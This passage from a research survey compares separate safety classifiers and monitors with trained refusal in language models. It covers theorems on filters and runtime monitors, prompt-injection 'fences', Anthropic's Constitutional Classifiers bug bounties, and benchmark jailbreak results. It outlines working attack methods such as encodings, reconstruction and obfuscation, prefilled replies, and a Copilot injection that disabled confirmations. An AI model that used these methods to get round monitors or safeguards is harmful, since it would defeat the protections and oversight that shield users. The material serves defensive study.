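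Ball and colleagues' theorem rests on cryptographic assumptions that certain problems have no fast solution. If those hold, there are language models for which no efficient prompt filter works, because harmful prompts are "computationally indistinguishable" from harmless ones. An efficient filter can then block the harmful prompts only by blocking harmless ones at almost the same rate. They also described a setting in which filtering the model's outputs is computationally intractable. They concluded that a filter with no access to the model's internals cannot ensure safety, and that an aligned system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgement.

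This result counts more against separate modules than any other result on filters, but it shows only that some models have this weakness, not that every deployed model does. The result on prompts also depends on the gap in resources, so it does not cover a filter with as much computing power as the model. Such a filter would roughly double the computation needed to read each request. A probe on the model's activations needs less computation because it uses work the model has already done, and the theorem does not cover it. This fits the case that *AI Security Leaderboard* makes for such probes.

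The theorem also does not show that trained refusal is safe. A judge may need as much computing power as the model, but a model with that power can still judge badly, and Wolf and colleagues' result still applies to it.

### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies mechanisms that monitor a program as it runs and stop it when its next step would break a policy. Such a monitor can use information about the run so far, but not about future steps or other runs that might have taken place. Schneider showed that it can enforce only safety properties. In this technical sense, a policy is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite point, so that a finite record of the run is enough to prove the violation.

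"No file goes to an unlisted address" is a safety property, but "Every request eventually gets an answer" is not, because at any moment the answer may still come. "The messages reveal nothing about the user's secrets" is not one either, because it depends on what the program would have sent if the secrets had been different, and a monitor observes only one run. A monitor can still guarantee secrecy by enforcing a stricter rule, such as a ban on sending any messages.

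A monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy is a safety property (Schneider's condition) and the monitor can recognise the forbidden step. A policy against dangerous replies would meet Schneider's condition, since a dangerous reply is complete at a definite point, but no known procedure reliably decides which replies are dangerous.

### A guarantee that assumes nothing about the model

David and colleagues built their framework for agents that test computer systems for weaknesses. These agents must attack some machines and leave all others alone, so refusing every attack would make them useless. In the main example, a client allows tests on all subdomains of one website. The agent may send at most 10,000 web requests, all of them GET or HEAD. It may not access local files or start other programs, and it may send its reports only to the operator's dashboard.

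An "alignment contract" C turns such an agreement into rules that a program can check. Each proposed action becomes an event e, with a type, parameters, a time and the agent's identity. Given the list τ of events that have already taken place, the monitor allows e only if all five of these conditions hold:

1. The target is in scope.
2. The contract allows this kind of action.
3. The contract does not explicitly forbid it.
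4. The action stays within the remaining budget.
5. Any disclosure that the event declares goes to an approved destination.

Let P be any finite sequence of actions that the model proposes, and let Run(P) be the actions that the monitor lets through. The soundness theorem is

Run(P) satisfies C, for every P

The proof is by induction on the actions the model proposes. An empty record satisfies the contract. Suppose the record satisfies it so far, and the model proposes another action. If the monitor denies the action, the record does not change. If the monitor allows it, the action has passed all five checks, so the longer record also satisfies the contract. The proof does not depend on why the model proposed the action, so the theorem also holds for a model that an attacker has hijacked or that is itself trying to break the rules.

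The proof is short because it assumes the difficult parts: that the monitor works correctly, that every relevant action reaches it before taking effect (complete mediation), and that the software that turns actions into events describes them accurately. David and colleagues checked the main theorems in Lean, a proof assistant, but Lean cannot check whether a real system meets these conditions.

It can be hard to describe an action accurately. A monitor in the operating system can detect that the agent has opened an encrypted connection to an approved machine, but not which type of web request the agent sends over it. To enforce the rule about GET and HEAD, engineers have to place the monitor where it can read the unencrypted request, such as in the browser or a proxy. "All subdomains" is also ambiguous, because a subdomain can lead to a server that belongs to another company. Someone has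 to decide whether the rule covers such servers before the monitor can apply it.

The guarantee does not cover the contents of an allowed message, which could conceal stolen data. It also doesn't cover information an agent conveys through the timing of its actions, or mistakes in the contract itself. David and colleagues suggest adding a layer that examines the meaning of requests, but they say it can be bypassed and prove nothing about it. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent is useful, because a monitor that blocked everything would satisfy any contract.

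This framework also shows why undecidability matters less for actions. Nobody can certify every new tool in advance, but the monitor can check each action when the tool attempts it, without predicting what the tool will do, provided the tool runs in a sandbox that prevents it from bypassing the monitor.

### Why the barrier must come before the first untrusted text

Someone has to write an alignment contract for each task. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) avoids this by comparing an agent with an ideal version of itself, called the reference agent. The method applies to agents that fix a plan from the user's request before they read anything untrusted. The reference agent follows the same plan under the same monitor, but its model never obeys instructions in untrusted text. The real agent is "relatively secure" if, whenever an injection lets an attacker distinguish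 between two values of the user's private data, some input to the reference agent would also let the attacker distinguish between them.

For example, an assistant may send its user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. If an injected instruction makes it send the calendar, the attacker learns only what a genuine meeting request would have revealed, so the assistant passes. If the injection also obtains a password reset code, the assistant fails, because the reference agent never sends one.

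*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) extends the comparison from leaks to unwanted actions. An agent has "relative integrity" if every action an attacker can cause is one the reference agent could also have taken, given the same trusted inputs and some untrusted text. The definition also applies to programs that run partly in an enclave (a protected area of a computer) and partly on a machine an attacker controls.

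The definition of relative integrity can be lenient. Suppose an agent has to pay an invoice, and text in the invoice tells it to change the payee. An agent that obeys still passes, because whoever wrote the invoice could have named that payee in the first place. It would fail if it also obeyed an instruction to make a second payment. The changed payee gets through because the plan trusts the invoice, and relative integrity does not detect weaknesses that the reference agent shares.

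The main positive result is that every plan of this kind is secure against both leaks and unwanted actions if the monitor uses a "fence". This means the monitor withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call, no later than when the agent first reads untrusted text, and does not give the tools back while that text can still influence the model.

To prove this, Dongol runs the real agent and the reference agent side by side. As long as the model follows the plan, both take the same steps. The model can attempt an injected call only after it has read untrusted text, and by that point the monitor will deny the call. The denied call changes nothing, so the reference agent can wait until the real agent returns to the plan. In the end, both agents have taken the same actions.

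How well a fence protects private data depends on when it goes up. Dongol considers an agent that reads an untrusted email and then a secret. If the fence goes up after both, an injected call can send the secret first. If it goes up between the two, the secret is protected, but an injected call right after the email can still send private data already in the agent's memory, perhaps from an earlier session. Only a fence that goes up before the email leaves no gap. Processor designers face a related problem, but they can put a barrier just before the code that would leak. In an agent, the leaking call comes from the injection itself, and the model may make that call at any point after reading it.

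Dongol tested other common defences on small model agents. The table gives the verdicts for a worst-case model, which obeys whatever the attacker wants.

| Defence | Prevents new leaks | Prevents new actions |
|---|---|---|
| Tools withdrawn at or before the first untrusted read | Yes | Yes |
| Tools withdrawn after that read | No | No |
| Agent may fetch only one approved web address | Yes | No |
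| Untrusted text goes to a second model that has no tools | No | Yes |
| The same, with answers based on secrets kept from being sent | Yes | Yes |
| User approves the use of a tool | No | No |
| User approves the exact message | Yes | Yes |
| Untrusted text marked as data, not instructions | No | No |

How much user approval protects against injected calls depends on what the user approves. If the user approves the use of the email tool, an injected call can use up that approval to send something else, whereas approving the exact message limits the call to sending that message. Even then, an attacker who can see when the agent sends messages may learn something about the private data.

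A fence also blocks legitimate work. In a model of a banking task from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, it blocked both an extra payment to the attacker and the payment the user had asked for. A list of known billers let the legitimate payment through and stopped payments to strangers, but an injection could still make the agent pay a listed biller twice. The theorem does not measure the loss of legitimate functions, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and loses them too.

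The theorem also does not cover agents whose model chooses each step as it goes along, which probably excludes most general-purpose coding agents. It holds only if each injection is a single tool call and the model's choice of when to obey does not depend on the secrets. Engineers have to make sure that the monitor controls what the agent reads as well as what it does, and that a new session keeps nothing from the old one. They also have to make sure that outsiders cannot add content to trusted sources, which rules out a calendar that accepts invitations from anyone.

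### Text and actions compared

Every positive result above reduces the decision to facts that a simple program can check, such as an address, a type of request, a running total or whether the agent has read untrusted text yet. The negative results concern decisions that depend on what a text means. For provable guarantees, this difference matters more than whether the system uses one model or two. The negative results apply to a separate content classifier as well as to trained refusal, because both have to judge meaning.

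Unlike advice, an action also has a last step inside the system, where a monitor can check it. A company could guarantee the safety of a chatbot that only chose from a list of approved replies, but few people would want to use it.

The negative theorems show that certain kinds of defence cannot be perfect, but they do not show whether trained refusal or classifiers are harder to bypass. Two imperfect defences can still differ greatly in how often they fail and how much work an attacker has to do, and only experiments can measure those differences.

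### Worst cases and practical attacks

Some constructions in these proofs resemble attacks that people use. Wolf and colleagues compare their result to jailbreaks that have the model play a malicious character. Their prompts string together sentences of bad behaviour and so also resemble "many-shot" attacks, which fill a long prompt with examples of a model complying.

The gap in training coverage that Pant and colleagues describe is also a familiar problem in practice. It is consistent with the drop in blocking that Yang and colleagues measured when harmful requests were written as jailbreaks. Attackers disguise the form of a request and spread it over several turns, much as Glukhov and colleagues describe.

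The arguments from undecidability and cryptography are further from practice. Simple rewording still often works, so attackers have little reason to exploit the limits of computation. Dongol cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The asymmetry that Ball and colleagues studied does arise in practice without cryptography, though, when a request is written in a rare language that a small classifier cannot interpret.

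Attacks on action monitors usually work by breaking one of the theorem's assumptions. Dongol analyses a flaw in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, that became public in 2025. Copilot asked the user to confirm each command but let the agent edit project files without asking, including one with a setting that turned off all confirmations. Text hidden in a source file could make the agent change that setting and then run a command. The monitor applied its rules correctly, but the agent could change them, so the monitor was not tamper-proof in Anderson's sense. Microsoft later made the agent ask before editing those settings. The coding agents that Li and colleagues tested broke a different assumption, complete mediation.

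## Tests of the same model with and without separate classifiers

An experimenter can send the same attacks to one model with and without a separate classifier, and attribute the difference in attack success to the classifier. Anthropic has published the most detailed tests of this kind. Its Constitutional Classifiers guard Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic built the classifiers and ran the tests itself, although outsiders carried out many of the attacks.

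Such a test measures what a classifier adds to a model that already refuses many requests. It does not show whether putting the same effort into more safety training would have worked as well.

### How the classifiers work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation of these classifiers. Developers begin with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The chemical weapons constitution forbids help with making or acquiring the most tightly controlled chemicals, but permits discussion of school chemistry, household products and the uses of common medicines.

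A "helpful-only" model, which follows instructions but has not been trained to refuse, then writes requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless replies. The developers translate and rephrase these examples and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks. They also add ordinary harmless requests from contractors. To cover a new threat, they can edit the constitution and generate new data.

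Training data based on the permitted categories improved the classifiers' detection of attacks by over 40%, probably because it helped the classifiers better distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that look similar.

The system has two classifiers, both fine-tuned language models. The input classifier reads the user's prompt before Claude answers. It also blocks attempts to agree on a code that would make the reply unreadable to anyone who hasn't seen the prompt.

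The output classifier reads the reply as Claude writes it. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply if the estimate exceeds a threshold. In training, each example has a label y, which is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one. The classifier learns by minimising

L = λ·L_NTP + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ)

where pₜ is its estimate after t tokens and BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the label. L_NTP is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, and λ sets how much it counts. Since the system cannot take back a decision to stop, a single high estimate is enough to end a reply. Training therefore gradually replaces pₜ with the highest estimate so far.

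### The prototype and the bug bounty

Sharma and colleagues first built a prototype classifier system from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and used it to guard the same model. They set the thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible, and the system refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which was far too much for a commercial product.

They then offered rewards of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten forbidden questions. Of the 405 people they invited, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. An answer counted if it contained at least half the relevant detail in the helpful-only model's answer. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417).

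None of the 113 reports that participants submitted answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

Some of these partial successes probably overstate what an attacker could learn. Participants often scored points by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless, or by getting very long answers that happened to mention the right terms. But answers with more than half the detail earned no extra reward, so participants had little reason to look for stronger attacks.

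One report appeared to show a complete success, but a software bug had let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged a reply. The researchers did not count it because the classifiers themselves had worked, though an attacker would still have benefited from the bug.

Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to explain why partial answers matter less than a universal jailbreak. Suppose that building a weapon takes 50 steps, and that an attacker completes a step with probability 0.95 after a full answer and 0.50 after a half-detailed one. With a helpful-only model, the chance of completing every step is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If the attacker gets full answers 60% of the time and half-detailed answers otherwise, which is roughly how the best participant did, the chance per step is

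0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

and the chance of completing all 50 steps is about two in a million. The model exaggerates the benefit, as the researchers acknowledge, because a real attacker could notice a failed step and ask again.

### Trained refusal and classifiers on the same prompts

The researchers also took a random 10% of the queries from the bug bounty and ran them on several versions of the system.

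| Version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only | about 16% |
| With safety training | about 14% |
| With safety training and the input classifier | 2% |
| With safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Safety training stopped about one in eight of the attacks that worked on the helpful-only model, and the classifiers stopped about 96% of the rest. This is unusually direct evidence for separate modules, because the tests used the same model and prompts throughout.

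However, the comparison does not hold false refusals constant. These classifiers came from the prototype that refused 44% of ordinary traffic, and a model trained to refuse that often would also have stopped many more attacks. Participants had also disguised their questions so heavily that even the helpful-only model rarely gave a harmful answer, so the results don't show how well safety training handles plainer requests.

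These prompts succeeded even less often against an improved version of the classifiers, which refused about 1.74% of traffic. The prototype's high refusal rate is therefore less likely to explain the whole difference. But participants had written the prompts to attack the prototype, so the improved version did not face an attacker who could adapt to it.

### The later version and its costs

To make a version customers could use, Sharma and colleagues trained new classifiers from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and used them to guard an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They wrote a longer list of permitted content, added training data and reset the thresholds. This version covered only chemical weapons.

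Anthropic tested Claude with and without separate classifiers, using 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. Without the classifiers, 86% of the attacks succeeded, and with them 4.4% did. The first figure is high because the researchers combined several known techniques in their prompts and discarded any prompt that failed on a helpful-only model, so it isn't an estimate of how often ordinary attacks on Claude succeed.

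Sharma and colleagues report much the same result for attacks that used techniques missing from the classifiers' training data. No single technique got answers to all ten test questions. However, they chose the thresholds partly by how many attacks the classifiers caught in their own jailbreak dataset, which could make the results look somewhat better than they would on new attacks. An automated test also doesn't involve a person who changes tactics after each refusal.

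When an output classifier stops a reply partway through, the user has already read the beginning, which may be harmful. In a separate check of 10,000 attacks, 117 replies revealed harmful information before the classifier stopped them.

The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. This increase, about 19 conversations, was not statistically significant. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. Sharma and colleagues compared them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet instructed to act as a classifier, with no special training. All three versions of the instructed model stopped fewer attacks, refused more harmless requests and cost more to run.

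The classifiers interfered more with conversations about chemistry. In 1,000 chemistry conversations from a public collection, Claude refused 3.6% by itself, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, but 26% of those in GPQA, a benchmark of much harder science questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes while catching the same share of attacks, so Sharma and colleagues think the classifiers lacked the knowledge to recognise advanced but harmless chemistry. This explanation fits the objection that a separate judge may understand less than the model it guards.

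### A universal jailbreak in the public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could try to jailbreak a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic reports that 339 people got past at least one question. They held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours on the task.

Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak. It called another participant's jailbreak borderline, because the participant had to supply parts of one answer and change the prompt substantially for some questions. The other two got detailed answers to every question, but Anthropic did not consider their methods universal. In a later summary, Anthropic attributes the universal jailbreak to the bug bounty, but its original account shows that it came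 from this demonstration.

The most successful approaches were encodings, role play, harmless substitutes for revealing words, and prompt injection. Participants had some advantages over real attackers. They learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to build a weapon would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week and did not investigate users who repeatedly triggered them, as it could in normal use. However, real attackers would not be limited to seven days.

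### One classifier for the whole conversation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes the second generation of classifiers, which began with further attacks on the first. Two kinds of attack worked. In reconstruction attacks, the attacker splits a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces and has the model reassemble it. In obfuscation attacks, the attacker has the model disguise its reply so that an output classifier without access to the prompt does not recognise the content. Glukhov and colleagues had predicted this weakness in 2023.

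These disguises make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but this fell to 32.3% with one attack format and 49% with another. An attacker who got past the classifiers would therefore have received less reliable instructions. But the loss differs so much between formats that attackers can probably find others that reduce accuracy less.

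Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt and then checks the reply against it as the model writes. This needed no special training because Anthropic's existing input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges. The change increased the compute used by the safeguards by about 50%, because a larger model now had to read the replies.

The researchers counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that got at least half-detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. Red teamers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the first-generation system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, less than half as many per query. Four of the attacks on the first-generation system got half-detailed answers to all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and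 it took 100 hours to find.

The older system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4, so this was not strictly a test on the same model. The researchers think the change of model made little difference, because their earlier work had found that robustness depended mainly on the classifier.

### A cheap first check

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a large classifier on all of them wastes computation. The next system used a small classifier to screen every exchange and sent only the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a larger one. When the small classifier flags a harmless exchange, this usually only adds some computation, because the larger one makes the final decision. The developers could therefore make the first check very sensitive without refusing many more harmless requests.

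This system used less than a fifth as much compute as the exchange classifier. The two-stage design accounts for only part of the saving, because the developers also moved to newer models and more efficient software. The new second-stage classifier alone used a third as much compute as its predecessor. Red teamers found 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, nearly the same rate as with the exchange classifier, but they needed less time to find each one, an average of 33 hours.

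Participants in the bounty programme found no jailbreak that made the model answer every question in about as much detail as an unguarded model. Expert red teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort. The lack of a successful jailbreak in a bounty programme therefore does not show that skilled attackers would fail.

### Probes on the model's internal state

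The final change was to replace the small classifier with a probe on Claude's activations. At each token t, the probe combines the activations ψₜ from all of the model's layers into one estimate of the probability of harm:

p = σ(Wᵀψₜ + b)

Here W and b are numbers that the probe learns, and σ converts the result into a value between 0 and 1. The probe adds almost no computation. A probe on the largest version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, would need about 20,000 times less computation per token than a small separate model used as a classifier.

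One difficulty in training such a probe is that the labels apply to whole exchanges, but a harmful exchange may begin with a harmless passage. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for correctly rating that passage as harmless. The researchers therefore gave the most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger a refusal. Each change reduced attack success, and the two together reduced it most.

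The researchers compared detectors on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, with each detector set to refuse 0.1% of a collection of public conversations. The probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, fewer than the small separate classifier and almost as few as the larger one, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier worked better than either alone, and better than combining two separate classifiers, because the probe's errors overlapped less with the classifier's.

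Anthropic says a model's internal representations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its final output. This comparison cannot confirm this claim because it used a fixed set of attacks that nobody could adapt to the probe.

### Results for the production system

In the system that Anthropic built for production, a probe checks every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and escalates about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The final score for an escalated exchange is

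z = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

and the system blocks the exchange if the score is too high. The table compares the systems, using figures from *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

| System | Cost of safeguards, relative to first generation | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 red-team queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100% | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
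| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two separate stages | 27.8% | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The classifiers now need much less computation, and the evidence for this is strong. On traffic to Claude Opus 4, the production system would add only about 1% to the computation needed to run the model.

The improvement in false refusals is smaller than the 87% drop Anthropic reports. That figure compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. But a first-generation design refused only 0.073% of production traffic when Anthropic measured it again for the newer study. The two middle systems refused slightly less than the final one. All of these rates count every refused query, including any that were harmful, so the rate of false refusals may be lower.

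Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and sent about 198,000 queries. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no jailbreak that answered all eight questions at even half detail. This is the best result of the four systems, but the counts are too small to rank the newer ones. If the production system were exactly as vulnerable as the two-stage system, red teamers would find at most one vulnerability about half the time. The evidence that the newer designs beat the first generation is stronger, since red teamers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries to the newer systems, compared with 13 in 695,000 queries to the first generation.

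The absence of a universal jailbreak is also weaker evidence than the number of hours suggests. Participants in the 2025 demonstration spent about twice as long in total, and none of them succeeded until the sixth day.

### Thirteen guardrails on one open model

Wang and colleagues ran an independent test, although not of Anthropic's classifiers. They attacked Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta with its own safety training, using nine methods. They repeated the attacks with 13 guardrail variants added one at a time. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harm, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

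Averaged over the nine methods, attacks on the model alone succeeded 23.7% of the time. The best guardrail, a version of GuardReasoner that reasons about each prompt before the model receives it, lowered this to 13.5%. That is a much smaller reduction than Anthropic reported, but the effect differed greatly between X-Teaming and the other eight methods. X-Teaming, an automated attack that plans a conversation over several turns and adapts to the replies, succeeded 91% of the time without a guardrail and 92% with GuardReasoner. On the other eight methods, GuardReasoner reduced the average from about 15% to under 4%.

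Almost every guardrail failed against X-Teaming. The exception was GradientCuff, which analyses how the main model's tendency to refuse changes when the prompt changes slightly, but 64% of attacks still succeeded against it. X-Teaming succeeded at least 95% of the time against the three guardrails that examined the conversation history as well as the latest message. More context therefore doesn't help a module much unless it can recognise harmful intent that develops gradually.

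Adaptation alone did not defeat the guardrails. LLM-Fuzzer, which also adapts but sends single prompts, succeeded 49% of the time on the unguarded model and only 1% of the time against GuardReasoner.

One module, SmoothLLM, made the system less safe. It scrambles some characters in several copies of a prompt and compares the model's replies. Adding it raised the average attack success rate to 30.3%, and raised the success rate of one multi-turn attack from 22.7% to 89.3%. This can happen because SmoothLLM changes what the model reads instead of only blocking text.

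The results also show that a guardrail's detection rate alone can mislead. Prompt Guard, a very small classifier from Meta, let through every harmful request in Bengali, but only 4.4% of those attacks succeeded because Llama 3 itself rarely gave a harmful answer. The success rate was the same without Prompt Guard.

The stronger guardrails had clear drawbacks. GuardReasoner used the most memory and caused some of the longest delays, while most of the others added no more than half a second. One version of SelfDefend, which asks a second language model to check each prompt, blocked 22.1% of harmless prompts that looked alarming. GradientCuff blocked 8.3% of ordinary requests. When Wang and colleagues combined security, speed, memory and false refusals in one score, Prompt Guard ranked first, even though it missed about 60% of attacks. A developer who chose a guardrail by that score would get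 a module that uses few resources but gives little protection against many kinds of attack.

Anthropic's classifiers probably did better partly because their task was easier. They detect help with a few kinds of weapon, whereas the guardrails in this comparison had to detect many kinds of harm. Anthropic also trained its classifiers on large amounts of data written for that purpose.

### Whether more training would have worked as well

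None of these experiments included a comparable effort to improve trained refusal. Anthropic added purpose-built classifiers to Claude and compared the result with Claude protected only by its existing safety training, which has to cover every kind of harm. To compare the two designs fairly, researchers would have to train Claude itself on the same weapons data, match the two versions' false refusal rates, and have new red teamers attack both.

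In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned a model on successful attacks and found that what it learned did not carry over reliably, for instance from ordinary text to code. They published no figures for this, so the size of the problem is unclear. They also note that methods that change the main model's weights could use their synthetic data, and that nobody yet knows whether those methods alone could match the classifiers.

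Some evidence suggests that general safety training can interfere with a narrow task. Classifiers built from three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku received identical further training, and the version with only pre-training became the best classifier. The version with safety training did worse, probably because it had already learned a broader idea of harm. For example, it might treat any discussion of explosives as forbidden even though the constitution covered only chemical weapons. A separate classifier can start without general safety training, but the main model needs it for harms the classifier doesn't cover. The chemical-weapons classifiers weren't trained to stop someone from planning a bank robbery, so Claude's own refusals were the only protection against that.

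## Safety components built into the model itself

Safety training has improved since Anthropic tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and some models now resist most known jailbreaks without a separate classifier. Developers have also built designs that fall between trained refusal and a separate module. Some have the model check a request or a draft before replying, and others add small components that read the model's internal state.

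### How well training alone now does

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) ran 46 tests of safety, security and privacy on 121 models. Its jailbreak score averages the results of three attacks, called Jailbroken, Cipher and PAIR. Jailbroken puts harmful requests into known misleading forms, such as role play, and Cipher encodes them. PAIR uses a second language model to write the attack and keep rewriting it to suit the target. A score of 100 means no attack succeeded. The last column gives a separate score for answering harmless requests, and a higher score means fewer false refusals.

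| Model | Jailbroken | Cipher | PAIR | Average | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 99.7 | 99.1 | 97.0 | 98.6 | 78.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 82.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 98.8 | 96.8 | 75.0 | 90.2 | 87.9 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 96.8 | 99.7 | 23.0 | 73.2 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.9 | 96.2 | 20.0 | 70.3 | 94.4 |

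Qwen3.5 is Alibaba's family of open-weight models, which anyone can download. The five versions with 4 to 122 billion parameters scored between 98.6 and 99.5, higher than every model the researchers reached through a company's API. The researchers ran the Qwen models on their own machines, while the API models kept any content filters their providers use. Training alone therefore did at least as well against these attacks as systems that may also have had separate modules.

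Qwen3.5's lead over Claude is tiny, and most of the API models were small versions last tested in late 2025, so the result does not show that Qwen3.5 is harder to jailbreak than the API companies' best systems. Size also matters up to a point, since the Qwen3.5 models with 2 billion and 0.8 billion parameters scored only 63 and 55.

The larger Qwen models refuse many harmless requests. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, Qwen3.5-27B scored 43 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 81, although Qwen did better on the other three tests of false refusals. Across all models, those that resisted jailbreaks better tended to refuse more harmless requests (the two scores had a correlation of −0.39).

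### Why known attacks can flatter a model

A developer can train a model on any public attack, and the model may then resist that attack but not new ones. High scores on known attacks can therefore be misleading, as the table suggests. Grok 4 Fast resisted about 97% of the Jailbroken attacks and nearly all the Cipher attacks, both of which use fixed methods, but only 23% of the PAIR attacks, which adapt. The gap between a model's scores on its best and worst jailbreak categories averaged 47 points.

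Qwen3.5 also did well against PAIR, so it has not merely memorised a list of prompts. But PAIR dates from 2023, and developers can produce PAIR attacks in bulk for training. The researchers tested only in English and sent each prompt only once. None of the three attacks spreads a request over several turns, unlike X-Teaming, which defeated almost every guardrail that Wang and colleagues tested.

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 open models with 56 known jailbreak techniques. OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models and a reasoning model from the Qwen3-Next family were the safest. Newer models were often safer than older ones from the same company, but three models from 2025 did worse than Llama 3.1 8B, which was more than a year older.

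The same study found a weakness that ordinary jailbreak tests miss. Some APIs let a customer write the first words of the model's reply. Using this feature raised attack success against the model Seed-OSS-36B from 0.6% to 96.5%. Putting similar text at the end of the user's prompt made little difference to recently aligned models. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that trained refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of the reply. A person using an ordinary chat window cannot write the start of the reply, and a provider can remove the feature from its API.

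### Drafting an answer and then checking it

In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models to summarize their intended answer before deciding whether to give it. A jailbreak can disguise the purpose of a request, but the purpose usually becomes obvious once the model starts to answer. The model therefore writes a summary of one to five sentences, compares it with a safety policy, and then answers or refuses. The provider hides the summary and the check from the user.

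The researchers built about 80,000 training examples, more than half of them harmless, and used them to retrain small Llama and Qwen models. They also trained a second version by reinforcement learning. For a harmful request, its reward was

r = 0.45·S(draft) + 0.45·S(reply) + 0.1·F

where S is 1 if Llama Guard rates the text as safe and F is 1 if the model follows the required format. For harmless requests close to the boundary, nearly half the reward depended on not refusing. Llama Guard is normally a separate module, but here it taught the model instead of guarding it.

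Four of the attacks in their tests adapt to the target. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests. A classifier that was not used in the reinforcement learning judged whether attacks succeeded. The last column also includes plain requests and three attacks that do not adapt.

| Version | PAIR | GPTFuzzer | ReNeLLM | TAP | Average of all tests |
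|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42% | 80% | 24% | 50% | 35% |
| Original model with Llama Guard | 23% | 0.3% | 3% | 28% | 13% |
| Retrained on examples | 10% | 4% | 2% | 11% | 4% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

On average, the retrained model with no separate module did better than the original model with one. This is the best evidence here for the monolithic design, because the underlying model and the attack methods were the same. Suitable training can also make a small model much more resistant to adaptive attacks. The original Qwen2.5 7B gave harmful answers to 67% of PAIR attacks, compared with 1% for the version trained by reinforcement learning.

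However, the comparison favours training, much as Anthropic's tests favoured classifiers. Cao and colleagues trained the model on purpose-built data but used Llama Guard without modifying it. Their data included examples from PAIR and GPTFuzzer, though not from TAP or ReNeLLM. All four attacks adapt their wording to the target, but they are older than the defence and were not designed to mislead the checking step. The researchers were also testing their own method, and their results for these models are not direct evidence about Qwen3.5.

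Some of the improvement comes from the drafting itself. Cao and colleagues reimplemented an OpenAI method in which the model reasons about safety policies before it answers but doesn't write a draft. In a smaller test with two types of attack, attacks succeeded 10% of the time against that model and 7% against the one that drafts first. Drafting probably matters less in the version trained by reinforcement learning, because the reward discourages harmful drafts, which teaches the model to refuse before it reaches the check.

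After this kind of training, both models refused fewer harmless requests, whether ordinary or alarming-looking, than the original versions did. But the Qwen version trained by reinforcement learning refused about 11% of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, up from about 1%. The Llama version's average score in mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell from 61.9% to 57.6%, while adding Llama Guard instead barely changed the score.

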